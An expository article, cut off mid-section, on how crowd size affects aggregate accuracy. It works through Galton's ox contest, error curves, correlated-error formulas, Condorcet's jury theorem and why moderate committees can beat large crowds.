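# Crowd size and accuracy: why adding judges helps less and less, and what logarithmic models of group size assume

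## How a crowd's accuracy is measured

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of an aggregate, an answer that combines many people's separate answers, to be closer to the truth than most of the individual answers. Statisticians, psychologists and forecasters have studied it for over a century, and much of their work concerns how many people are needed and how much each additional judge helps. Crowd size, written N, is the number of individual judgements in the aggregate.

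The standard example comes from a livestock show in Plymouth in 1906. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards afterwards, threw out thirteen that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787 guesses from lowest to highest. Galton (1907) reported in *Vox Populi* that the middle guess was 1207 lb. The ox weighed 1198 lb, so the crowd's guess was 9 lb too high, an error of 0.8 per cent.

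Those figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and the organiser's letter and found that the ox weighed 1197 lb and the middle guess was 1208 lb, an error of 11 lb. Galton's handwritten draft gives the 11 lb error but miscopies the ox's weight, and he seems to have altered the wrong number to make the sums agree. Dietrich and List (2026) still repeat the old figures in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. The arithmetic mean of the 787 guesses, which Galton published only after a correspondent named Hooker asked for it, was 1197 lb, the same as the ox's weight.

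Most individual competitors did much worse. A quarter guessed 1162 lb or less, and another quarter guessed 1236 lb or more. Based on Galton's table of percentiles, roughly one person in nine came closer to the truth than the median did, and exactly one person guessed 1197 lb.

### Combining the answers

People can give three kinds of answer to a question, and each has its own usual method of combination. Galton's competitors gave numbers, which are mostly combined by taking either the mean or the median (the middle value). The argument over which is better began within weeks of Galton's article. He preferred the median on democratic grounds, since a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. Dietrich and List add that a few absurd guesses, such as zero or a million pounds for the ox, would leave the median where it was but distort the mean. They also point out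 that the median only requires answers that can be ranked, so it works for exam grades, where an average of A and C has no meaning.

When a crowd estimates a large quantity, very high guesses can distort the mean, because nobody can guess below zero but plenty of people guess ten times too many. In 2013 a Dutch casino chain invited visitors to estimate the number of imitation pearls in a giant champagne glass, which held 12,564. The mean of the 369,260 entries was 74,936, nearly six times the truth, according to *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018). Van Dolder and van den Assem therefore used the geometric mean, which is the Nth root of the product of N guesses. For guesses of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the ordinary mean is 3,700 and the geometric mean is 1,000. The geometric mean of the pearl guesses was 10,168, which is 19 per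 cent too low, but in the 2015 contest the geometric mean was 86 per cent too high.

When people choose between two options, the crowd's answer is usually the majority vote. With more than two options, it is usually the most popular answer, which may get well under half the votes. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, describes how a majority's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the individual voters. When people give probabilities, the simplest method is to average them. If three forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95, the crowd's forecast is 0.75.

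### Measuring the error

Absolute error is the distance between an answer and the truth, in either direction. Galton's median of 1208 lb for an ox that weighed 1197 lb has an absolute error of 11 lb. Squared error is the square of that distance, here 121, so large misses count for more. Suppose two judges each miss by 20 lb, while in another pair one judge is right and the other misses by 40 lb. Both pairs have an average absolute error of 20 lb, but the average squared error is 400 for the first pair and 800 for the second. A vote is either right or wrong, so its accuracy over many questions is the share it gets right.

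Probabilities need a different measure because a forecast of 70 per cent is never entirely wrong. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 for rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures above. On that scale, his ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a forecaster who said 30 per cent every time, when it rained on three of the ten occasions.

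Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report a probability they did not believe. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 0.7 can expect to score 0.21 by saying so. Reporting 1 instead worsens the expected score to 0.30, because the forecast then scores a full point on each of the three days in ten that stay dry.

Some researchers report the crowd's rank among its own members instead of its distance from the truth. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) did this for 1,000 questions, taking the median for numerical answers and the most popular choice for the rest. On average, the crowd ranked at the 66th percentile on numerical questions and the 60th on multiple-choice ones. The crowd's percentile also depends on how many people tie with it. If 90 people in 100 pick the right option and the crowd does too, this method puts the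 crowd at about the 55th percentile. If only 40 pick it and the crowd is still right, the crowd ranks at about the 80th, even though its answer is equally accurate.

A crowd's mean guess can be more accurate than most of its members' guesses and still be far from the truth. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked 139 students how many pages a book had. The mean guess was 561, which was 28 per cent below the true count of 784, but it was closer than the guesses of 63 per cent of the students.

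### Why an average can beat the people in it

Galton's ox weighed 1197 lb. Three guesses of 1150, 1180 and 1270 lb would miss by 47, 17 and 73 lb, or about 46 lb on average. Their mean, 1200 lb, would miss by only 3 lb, because the low and high errors mostly cancel. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, the psychologists Larrick and Soll call this bracketing. Whenever two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, their average must be closer to it than the two estimates are on average. In Larrick and Soll's experiments, people commonly expected an average to be only as accurate as the typical person in it.

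If all three guesses err in the same direction, such as 1210, 1230 and 1280 lb, they miss by 13, 33 and 83 lb. Their mean, 1240 lb, misses by 43 lb, which is exactly the average miss, because no errors cancel. The mean is then only as accurate as the guess of one of the three people picked at random would be on average.

The squared error of the mean always equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance, which measures their spread around the mean. For the first trio, that is 2609 − 2600 = 9, the square of the mean's 3 lb error. Nobre and Fontanari point out that more varied guesses don't necessarily make a better crowd, because a wild guess raises both the average squared error and the variance. If the 1270 lb guess were 1600 lb instead, the variance would rise sharply, but the mean would be off by 113 lb.

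None of this guarantees that the aggregate is more accurate than most of its members. The median is at least guaranteed to be more accurate than about half of them. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) explains that if the truth lies above the median, the median is closer to it than every guess below the median, and the reverse holds if the truth lies below. The mean has no such guarantee, and in the casino contests it was more accurate than only 10 to 14 per cent of the entries that went into it.

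### Drawing an error curve

Researchers measure the effect of crowd size with an error curve, which plots the average error of the aggregate against the number of judges, N. They start with a large pool of people who have all answered the same question, pick N of them at random, combine their answers and record the error. Then they return everyone to the pool and repeat the process hundreds or thousands of times. The average of the recorded errors is one point on the curve, and they get the other points by repeating the procedure with different values of N.

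The three ox guesses that straddled the truth are a small enough pool to work through by hand. With N = 1, the average error is 46 lb. With N = 2, the three possible pairs have means of 1165, 1210 and 1225 lb, and their errors of 32, 13 and 28 lb average 24 lb. With N = 3, the only possible crowd has an error of 3 lb. With larger pools, researchers can sample crowds at random. Nobre and Fontanari drew 10,000 random crowds at each size from 105 students' guesses at a jar of candies. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, drew from 61,635 players of a fantasy football game and averaged 100 random crowds for each point on the graph, plotting the score the crowd's pick earned instead of its error. When the crowd's answer is the mean and the error is squared, no draws are needed, because a short formula, which van Dolder and van den Assem use, gives the expected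 error at any crowd size.

How accuracy changes with crowd size (N) depends on the measure. The jar held 636 candies and the students' mean guess was 531, about 16 per cent too low. Most of that error is shared bias, the part that everyone has in common and that averaging cannot remove. As N grows, the crowd's mean tends to get closer to 531, so the average squared error keeps falling. But the chance of landing within 5 per cent of the truth was highest at N = 5, at 14 per cent, and by N = 20 a single guess picked at random was more likely to be that close. The mean of a small crowd sometimes lands near 636 by chance, which rarely happens with large crowds because their means stay close to 531.

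Drawing many crowds from one pool can mislead in ways that are easy to miss on a smooth graph. Two crowds of 60 from a pool of 105 must share at least 15 members and will typically share about 34. At N = 105 every draw is the same crowd, so the results show no scatter, even though another 105 students might have done differently. As Goldstein and colleagues note, plots of this type all converge on the result for the whole pool. That result is a single observation, however many crowds are drawn. A curve of the mean's error from Galton's 787 cards would end at zero, to the nearest pound, but that would not show that 787 people always guess an ox's weight exactly. Drawing more crowds also adds no new questions, so a curve from guesses about one jar describes accuracy only for that jar.

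Significance tests make this worse. They measure how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and with more observations, smaller differences look convincing. Suppose crowds of 50 miss by 10.0 on average and crowds of 60 by 9.9, with a standard deviation of 5 from draw to draw. With 100 draws at each size, the gap is about a seventh of its standard error, far too small to distinguish from chance. With 100,000 draws, it is about four and a half standard errors, which most journals would treat as overwhelming evidence, even though the extra draws only reuse answers from the same people.

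White, Rassweiler and colleagues argue in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* that a researcher running ecological simulations can choose the p-value by choosing the number of runs. The same argument applies here. They recommend reporting the size of the difference. For error curves, a sound margin of uncertainty must also be based on the number of people and the number of questions.

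### Counting doublings

Researchers often plot or model accuracy against the logarithm of crowd size. The base-2 logarithm of a crowd's size is the number of doublings needed to reach that size from one person. It is 3 for 8 people, 10 for 1,024, and about 9.6 for Galton's 787 competitors. Other bases only change the unit. In base 10, each unit is a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 people to 20 is the same length as the step from 500 to 1,000. If accuracy rises by the same amount with every doubling, the 10 people added in the first step improve it as much as the 500 added in the second.

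### Calculating and talking

Galton described his competitors' judgements as "uninfluenced by oratory". The competitors were a statistical group, meaning people who do not interact and whose separate answers someone else combines by calculation. The calculations above apply to this kind of group. The members of a discussion group instead talk and settle on one answer, called the consensus estimate. They need not take a mean or a median, and one confident person may sway them all, making the estimate better or worse.

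Discussion also makes crowd size harder to count, because four groups of five that each reach a consensus contain twenty people but produce four answers to average. The same people can produce different error curves depending on which of them are sampled together, so the Buenos Aires experiment in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) compared crowds drawn from the same few groups of five with crowds whose members each came from a different group.

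Many real crowds fall between the two. The casino's visitors were free to discuss their guesses. Simoiu and colleagues showed some participants the crowd's running answer before they gave their own, and on numerical questions the two measures of accuracy gave opposite results. The crowd's rank against people who had answered alone fell from the 66th percentile to the 63rd, but its average error improved from 22 per cent of the true value to 19 per cent.

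## Why averaging more estimates helps less and less

Averaging cannot cancel errors that point the same way, and a few lines of algebra give the amount that remains at any crowd size.

Suppose N judges each guess the dressed weight of many different cattle. A judge's error on one animal, the guess minus the truth, is b + u. The shared bias, b, is how far every judge's guesses are too high or too low on average over all the animals, perhaps because they all learned the trade on a heavier breed. The other part, u, varies from animal to animal and from judge to judge, and averages zero. The average of u² is the error variance, σ². The error correlation, ρ, measures how closely two judges' u's rise and fall together, and the average of one judge's u times another's is ρσ².

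The error of the crowd's mean is b plus ū, the average of the N values of u. Its square is

(b + ū)² = b² + 2bū + ū²

Over many animals ū averages zero, so the middle term drops out and leaves b² plus the average of ū². To find that average, write ū as the sum of the u's divided by N, and multiply out the square. It contains N terms in which a judge's u multiplies itself, each averaging σ², and N(N − 1) terms in which two different judges' u's multiply each other, each averaging ρσ². Dividing by N² gives

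[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

and so

expected squared error of the mean = b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

The first term is the shared bias. If everyone's guesses are 3 lb too high, their mean is too. The second term is error that differs from one animal to the next but affects many judges at once, such as a thick coat that makes a bullock look heavier. The third is private error, like one judge's poor view of the animal. Only the third term contains N, so a larger crowd can shrink only that term. The other two add up to the floor, the error that remains however large the crowd.

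Separating the first term from the second takes many questions. The students in Nobre and Fontanari's study underestimated the number of candies in a jar by 16 per cent. They may always underestimate candies, or something about that jar may have led them to guess low, and one jar isn't enough to tell which.

### A worked example

Suppose the judges guess 3 lb too high on average (b = 3), their errors have a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 lb), and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. The expected squared error of the average of N guesses is then 9 + 30 + 70/N. Adding judges shrinks only the 70/N, so the expected squared error can't fall below 39.

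| Crowd size (N) | Expected squared error | Gain from the last doubling | Share of removable error gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | – | 0% |
| 2 | 74 | 35 | 50% |
| 4 | 56.5 | 17.5 | 75% |
| 8 | 47.75 | 8.75 | 87.5% |
| 16 | 43.4 | 4.4 | 94% |
| No limit | 39 | – | 100% |

Each doubling of N reduces the squared error by half as much as the previous doubling. Under a logarithmic model, every doubling would reduce it by the same amount, 35, making it negative at N = 16.

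The last column would be the same for any values of b, σ² and ρ. One judge has (1 − ρ)σ² of removable error and a crowd of N has 1/N of that, so the crowd has removed a share of 1 − 1/N. Five judges remove 80 per cent, ten remove 90 per cent and a hundred remove 99 per cent. The values of b, σ² and ρ determine how much of the total error is removable, which here is 70 out of 109. If ρ were 0.9, it would be 10 out of 109. Ten judges would still remove 90 per cent of it, but the gain would be 9 points instead of 63.

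The gain from one more judge shrinks even faster. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2026) show in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that going from N judges to N + 1 reduces the expected squared error by (1 − ρ)σ²/(N(N + 1)). In the example, the second judge reduces the error by 35 points and the eleventh by 0.64, or 1.8 per cent as much. That percentage is the same for every value of b, σ² and ρ.

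The results above are for squared error. The typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) falls from 10.4 pounds with one judge to 7.3 with five and can never go below 6.2, so five judges achieve about 75 per cent of the possible improvement. The two measures differ more when there is no bias and no correlation. The typical error is then σ/√N, so halving it takes four times as many judges. Five judges remove 55 per cent of it, and removing 80 per cent takes 25.

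### The equivalent number of independent judges

Another way to express the cost of correlation is to ask how many judges with unrelated errors would do as well as the crowd. The mean of n such judges has an error variance of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance for N correlated judges gives

σ²/n = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N, so n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Shared bias doesn't affect the comparison, because both crowds have the same bias b. When the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.3, two judges are as accurate as 1.5 independent ones, four as 2.1, eight as 2.6 and sixteen as 2.9. As the number of judges N grows, the equivalent number of independent judges n approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

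Even weak correlation matters in a large crowd. At ρ = 0.01, a crowd the size of Galton's 787 competitors is equivalent to about 89 independent judges. At ρ = 0.05, it is equivalent to fewer than 20. Diebold and colleagues' estimates of ρ for professional economic forecasters, about 0.6 to 0.8, imply that a crowd of any size is equivalent to fewer than two independent judges.

The formula comes from the decision analysts Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They compared consulting several experts whose errors are related with consulting independent experts, mostly assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution. They found that positive dependence between the errors could greatly reduce precision. They also found that the value of each further source can fall very quickly, so that the total value levels off well below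 that of perfect information.

### From Gordon to Hogarth

Psychologists had measured such curves long before. In 1924 Kate Gordon asked 200 students to rank a set of weights by lifting them. A single student's ranking had an average correlation of 0.41 with the true order. When Gordon averaged the rankings of five students, the correlation rose to 0.68, and it reached 0.79 for ten, 0.86 for twenty and 0.94 for fifty. James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds*, in a passage that the bookseller Biblio quotes, calls Gordon's group "94 percent accurate", but the figure is the correlation for groups of fifty.

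J. Ridley Stroop replied in 1932 that the rise in correlation had little to do with groups. Averaging repeated rankings by one person also raises it, because the benefit comes from the number of judgements.

Robin Hogarth's *A Note on Aggregating Opinions* (1978) supplied a formula that fits Gordon's results well. Let r be the average correlation between one judge's answers and the truth, and c the average correlation between two judges' answers. The correlation between the crowd's mean and the truth is then

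r√N / √(1 + (N − 1)c)

If the judgments of Gordon's students were correlated only because they were all lifting the same weights, c would be r², or about 0.17. Hogarth's formula then predicts correlations of 0.71, 0.82, 0.90 and 0.95 for her four group sizes, each only slightly above what she found. Her students' errors must have been close to unrelated, which is why the correlation kept rising towards 1 as the groups grew.

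Experts' answers are usually more correlated with one another. Hogarth concluded that averaging eight to twelve of them comes close to the best attainable correlation with the truth in a wide range of cases. The exceptions were groups whose answers correlate weakly with one another, below about 0.3, and groups in which the average expert agrees with the truth more than with the other experts. He expected both to be rare.

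Later measurements seemed to support him. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. With c = 0.60, averaging thirteen judges raises the correlation with the truth by 26 per cent over one judge, and averaging an unlimited number raises it by 29 per cent. Broomell and Budescu take the measurements to suggest that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile.

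Hogarth's c is the correlation between judges' answers, whereas Clemen and Winkler's ρ is the correlation between their errors. Broomell and Budescu call the two formulas essentially equivalent, and the algebra does match, since the square of Hogarth's improvement ratio is N/(1 + (N − 1)c). But good judges' answers correlate simply because they are all close to the truth. Suppose the true weights of the cattle have a standard deviation of 100 lb, and each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 lb and are unrelated to the other judges' errors. The judges' answers then correlate at 0.99. By Hogarth's measure, a second judge adds almost nothing, because one judge's answers already correlate at 0.995 with the truth. Yet averaging ten judges cuts the expected squared error from 100 to 10. Putting the correlation between answers into the formula for the equivalent number therefore underestimates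 how much a crowd of competent people can gain.

Hogarth's measure also ignores shared bias. Judges who are all 50 lb too high on every animal have a perfect correlation with the truth.

### Different people or more people

Averaging ten judges removes 90 per cent of the error that averaging can remove, so adding more judges of the same kind can only reduce the remaining 10 per cent. Lowering the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, lowers the floor, which is the error that remains however many judges are added. In the worked example, sixteen judges with ρ = 0.3 have an expected squared error of 43.4, and adding more could not bring it below 39. With ρ = 0.1, four judges have an expected squared error of 41.5, and five have 37.

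The same trade-off applies to choosing a single recruit, and it can favour the less skilled candidate. Suppose the judges are unbiased and the first has an error variance of 100. One candidate is equally good but has similar training, and their errors correlate at 0.8. The average of their two estimates has an expected squared error of (100 + 100 + 160)/4 = 90. The other candidate is worse, with a variance of 150, but makes unrelated mistakes, so the expected squared error of the average is (100 + 150)/4 = 62.5. A recruit with unrelated errors would improve on the first judge alone at any variance below 300. In Hogarth's analysis, too, an expert who lowers the average correlation within a group can add more than the one with the best individual record.

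Finding such people is hard because judges often agree for reasons unrelated to how they think. Broomell and Budescu model each expert's opinion as a weighted average of several cues, such as medical tests or past stock prices, plus random noise. In their model, the correlation between opinions depends heavily on the correlation between the cues. If one doctor relies only on the first of two tests and another only on the second, but the tests correlate at 0.9, then the doctors' opinions also correlate at 0.9, apart from noise. Recruiting people who use different cues therefore helps little when those cues are highly correlated.

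Having judges with different biases also helps. If half of them learned on a heavy breed and guess 3 lb too high, and the other half learned on a light breed and guess 3 lb too low, the average bias is zero, which removes the 9 points that a shared 3 lb bias added to the floor.

### The diversity prediction theorem

The diversity prediction theorem is the identity that the squared error of the mean guess equals the average squared error of the guesses minus their variance. The social scientist Scott Page popularized it. It does not imply that more diverse crowds are more accurate, though people often cite it as proof of that. Nobre and Fontanari compare the debate over its value to one in evolutionary biology over the Price equation, which many researchers regard as a tautology.

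The squared error of a crowd's mean equals the average squared error of its guesses minus their variance, but this identity doesn't show how crowd size affects accuracy. If two people guess 1187 and 1213 lb for an ox that weighs 1197 lb, their average squared error is 178, their variance is 169, and their mean is off by 3 lb, for a squared error of 9. All three figures are the same if a hundred people guess 1187 and another hundred guess 1213.

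The crowd size N enters only through an assumption about where the guesses come from. Under the assumptions of the error formula, the average squared error of individuals is b² + σ² at every crowd size, which is 109 in the worked example. The expected variance of the guesses around their own mean is (1 − ρ)σ²(1 − 1/N), which is 0 for one judge, 35 for two and 52.5 for four. Subtracting these from 109 gives the same expected squared errors as the error formula. Under these assumptions, smaller crowds have larger expected errors only because, with fewer people, their guesses vary less on average.

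Nobre and Fontanari also looked for a link between variety and accuracy among crowds of equal size. In their random crowds of 10, 20, 40 and 60 jar guesses, the correlation between the relative spread and the relative error of the mean lay between −0.005 and 0.07. For 139 guesses about the length of a paper strip, it went from 0.28 at N = 10 to −0.11 at N = 60. If a wider spread reliably improved the mean, these correlations would be strongly negative. But the crowds all came from one pool of students and differed in spread only by chance, so the experiment has little bearing on deliberately recruiting people whose errors differ.

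### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation gave every judge the same bias and variance and every pair the same correlation, which real crowds never have. Diebold and colleagues prove that the curve has exactly the same shape for random crowds drawn from a fixed pool of unequal judges, once the results are averaged over every possible crowd. The variance in the formula becomes the average variance in the pool, and ρ becomes the average covariance divided by that average variance. Their proof assumes errors that average zero, but it only adds up squares and products of errors, so the same argument covers judges with unequal biases. The 1 − 1/N rule therefore holds for any such average curve, and a close fit to the formula is not evidence that the judges are alike.

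The theorem has two limits. The first is that it covers only crowds within the pool, and extrapolating to larger crowds can give impossible results. If the mean of Galton's 787 guesses had been exactly right, fitting the formula to that single ox would give ρ = −1/786 and a negative squared error for any crowd larger than 787.

The second is that people seldom join at random. When the best judge comes first, adding the next can make the average worse. Suppose the best judge has an error variance of 25 and the second 100, with unrelated errors. The best judge alone has an expected squared error of 25, while their simple average has 31.25. Giving the better judge 80 per cent of the weight reduces the error to 20. Diebold and colleagues set out the general formula for the best weights, which depend on how the judges' errors correlate. If these two judges' errors correlate at 0.5, the best weight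 for the second judge is zero. Above 0.5 it is negative, so the best combined estimate moves from the first judge's guess away from the second's.

A more serious failure occurs when the correlation changes as the crowd grows. Someone who assembles a panel may begin with four people from different backgrounds, whose errors correlate at 0.1, and then add their colleagues. If the average correlation among the final sixteen is 0.3, the expected squared error rises from 41.5 to 43.4, so the panel is slightly less accurate despite being four times as large. The error curve for this panel falls and then rises, which the formula with a constant ρ can never produce. Conversely, if a crowd starts in one office and then spreads to people with new information, its error can fall below the floor that its early members' errors implied. In either case, a curve based on random crowds drawn from the finished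 pool will not show how the error changed as the crowd grew.

The derivation does not assume a symmetrical distribution, so the formula for the mean's expected squared error holds even when a few guesses are enormous. Skew only makes σ² large and often moves the average guess away from the truth, which raises b. In Nobre and Fontanari's jar experiment, the most common guess was about half the true number, while a long tail of high guesses pulled the mean up. Guesses for the paper strip were nearly symmetrical, and their mean was 22.0 cm against a true value of 22.4 cm. The chance of landing within 5 per cent of the truth rose steadily with crowd size for the strip but peaked at five people for the jar.

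The median, the usual remedy for skew, does not follow the formula because its bias depends on the size of the crowd. Suppose people guess independently, and each has a three in four chance of guessing 100, the right answer, and a one in four chance of guessing 500. A single guess has an expected squared error of 40,000. For the mean of N guesses, the error is 10,000 + 30,000/N, which is 16,000 for five people and never falls below 10,000. The median of five has a slightly larger error, 16,563, because sometimes three or more of the five guess 500. With seven people, the median's error is 11,289 and the mean's is 14,286. As the crowd grows further, the median's error approaches zero. Going from one person to five removes 59 per cent of the median's error, compared with the 80 per cent that the 1 − 1/N rule would give.

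## Majority votes: when more voters help and when they hurt

Adding randomly chosen judges to an average never raises its expected squared error, but adding voters to a majority vote can make it less accurate. A larger crowd is more likely to pick whichever answer most people lean towards, right or wrong.

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the basic case in 1785. A question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each of N voters picks the correct one with the same probability p, and the votes are independent, so one voter's success gives no clue to another's. If N is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

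P(N) = the sum of C(N, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than N/2

where k is the number of correct votes and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from N. With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

| Crowd size (N) | Voters right 60% of the time | Voters right 40% of the time |
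|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 |
| 21 | 0.826 | 0.174 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.021 |

Condorcet's jury theorem covers the middle column. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises with each larger odd N and approaches 1. The right-hand column shows the opposite case, where p is below one half and accuracy falls towards 0. When 101 people are each wrong 60 per cent of the time, their majority is wrong 98 per cent of the time.

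The gain from extra voters has a simple form. Suppose N is odd and two more people vote. They change the result only if the first N split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. Writing m for (N + 1)/2, the smallest possible majority, the change in accuracy is

P(N + 2) − P(N) = C(N, m) [p(1 − p)]ᵐ (2p − 1)

If each voter is right with probability p = 0.6, adding two voters at a time, starting from one, raises the majority's accuracy by 0.048, 0.035, 0.028, 0.023 and 0.020. (Adding one voter to an odd-sized group makes no difference if a coin toss settles ties, so four voters are only as accurate as three.) The gains keep shrinking, and the ratio of each gain to the one before rises towards 4p(1 − p), which is 0.96 for p = 0.6 and 0.64 for p = 0.8. Extra voters therefore go on changing the majority's accuracy for much longer on a question near fifty-fifty than on one that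 80 per cent of people get right.

Real voters break the theorem's assumptions in several ways. They differ in skill, so if someone who is right 90 per cent of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time. They also share evidence, training and blind spots. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a secret ballot stops people from copying each other but does not make their votes independent, because a lying witness who fools one juror has probably fooled others. These shared influences make some questions much harder than others for the whole crowd.

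### Committees that face easy and hard questions

In *Smaller crowds outperform larger crowds and individuals in realistic task conditions*, the psychologist Mirta Galesic and two colleagues ask why juries, central bank boards and parliamentary committees are so small if large crowds are wise (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?*, 2018). They answer that a committee handles many questions without knowing beforehand which will be easy and which surprisingly hard. Most are easy, meaning most experts get them right, but most experts get the few surprisingly hard ones wrong.

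Suppose 60 per cent of the questions are easy, with voters right 80 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent are hard, with voters right 40 per cent of the time.

| Crowd size (N) | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.352 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.317 | 0.692 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.290 | 0.696 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.267 | 0.695 |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.247 | 0.692 |
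| 21 | 0.999 | 0.174 | 0.669 |
| 101 | 1.000 | 0.021 | 0.608 |

Accuracy is highest with seven voters. Going from seven to nine raises accuracy by 1.4 points on the easy questions but lowers it by 2.3 points on the hard ones. Hard questions are less common, but the loss still slightly outweighs the gain. A very large crowd gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong, so its accuracy settles at 0.60, below that of one voter. Galesic explained in a Santa Fe Institute news release that a small group is a noisy sample of the experts, so it can be right by chance when most of them are wrong. Here, seven voters are right on 29 per cent of the hard questions, and 101 voters on 2 per cent.

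### When the peak appears

In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015) gave two conditions for a moderate group size to be best. Voters' accuracy must be further above chance on easy questions than it is below chance on hard ones, and easy questions must outnumber hard ones. In *Collective problem solving*, a set of slides on the same work, Galesic (2017) replaced the second condition with the requirement that the average expert be right more than half the time over all the questions.

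Neither version is quite enough. Let s be the share of easy questions, a the accuracy of one voter on them, and d the accuracy of one voter on the hard ones. By the formula for two extra voters, adding a pair changes overall accuracy in proportion to

s [a(1 − a)]ᵐ (2a − 1) − (1 − s) [d(1 − d)]ᵐ (1 − 2d)

Accuracy peaks at an intermediate group size if this quantity starts positive and later turns negative. It turns negative when d is closer to one half than a is, because the losses on hard questions then continue after the gains on easy ones have run out. It doesn't start positive if the easy questions are so easy that extra voters have little to correct. With 60 per cent easy questions at a = 0.99 and the rest at d = 0.4, all of Galesic's conditions hold, yet accuracy falls immediately, from 0.754 for one voter to 0.741 for three. If a is closer to one half than d is, accuracy can fall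 first and then rise, so the best size is either one voter or as many as possible.

Galesic's slides give average accuracies on easy and hard questions in four fields. The thresholds and best sizes below come from putting those averages into the formula and, for the last three columns, assuming that 60 per cent of the questions are easy.

| Field | Easy | Hard | Share of easy questions needed for a peak | Best size | Accuracy at that size | One expert |
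|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 0.88 | 0.34 | 47% | 3 | 0.683 | 0.664 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.41 | 31% | 7 | 0.707 | 0.650 |
| Economics | 0.86 | 0.43 | 28% | 5 | 0.735 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge | 0.86 | 0.38 | 39% | 5 | 0.700 | 0.668 |

These sizes are close to the five to nine members that Galesic says can match or beat larger teams when surprising mistakes are possible. The best committee beats a single expert by only two to six percentage points, but it beats a very large crowd by eight to fourteen, since the crowd would score 0.60 in every row.

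The weakness is that each row reduces a range of difficulty to two averages, which alone can create a peak. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the jury theorem for questions of varying difficulty. Suppose voters' accuracy is above one half by any given margin at least as often as it is below by the same margin, so that questions that 55 per cent of people get right, for example, are at least as common as questions that 45 per cent get right. Then a larger crowd is never less accurate. Its accuracy rises towards the share of questions that most people get right, plus half the share on which they are evenly split.

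Suppose 70 per cent of questions are easy, with accuracies spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and 30 per cent are hard, with accuracies spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.5. Helpful questions outnumber misleading ones at every distance from 0.5, so by Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem majority accuracy never falls as voters are added, and it approaches 70 per cent. The two-value model, which uses only the averages of 0.75 and 0.35, wrongly predicts a peak of 72 per cent at fifteen voters and then a decline towards 70. Large crowds become less accurate if, among questions near fifty-fifty, misleading ones outnumber helpful ones, and the two averages don't show whether they do.

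### One cue that everyone shares

Hard questions can also arise because voters rely on the same information. Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, modelled animals choosing between two options, such as two feeding sites, using two cues. Each animal samples one cue for itself, such as a sound only nearby animals can hear. The other cue, such as a landmark, looks the same to the whole group, so either all of them read it correctly or none does. Each animal follows its private cue with probability p and the shared one otherwise, then votes for the option that cue indicates, and the majority decides.

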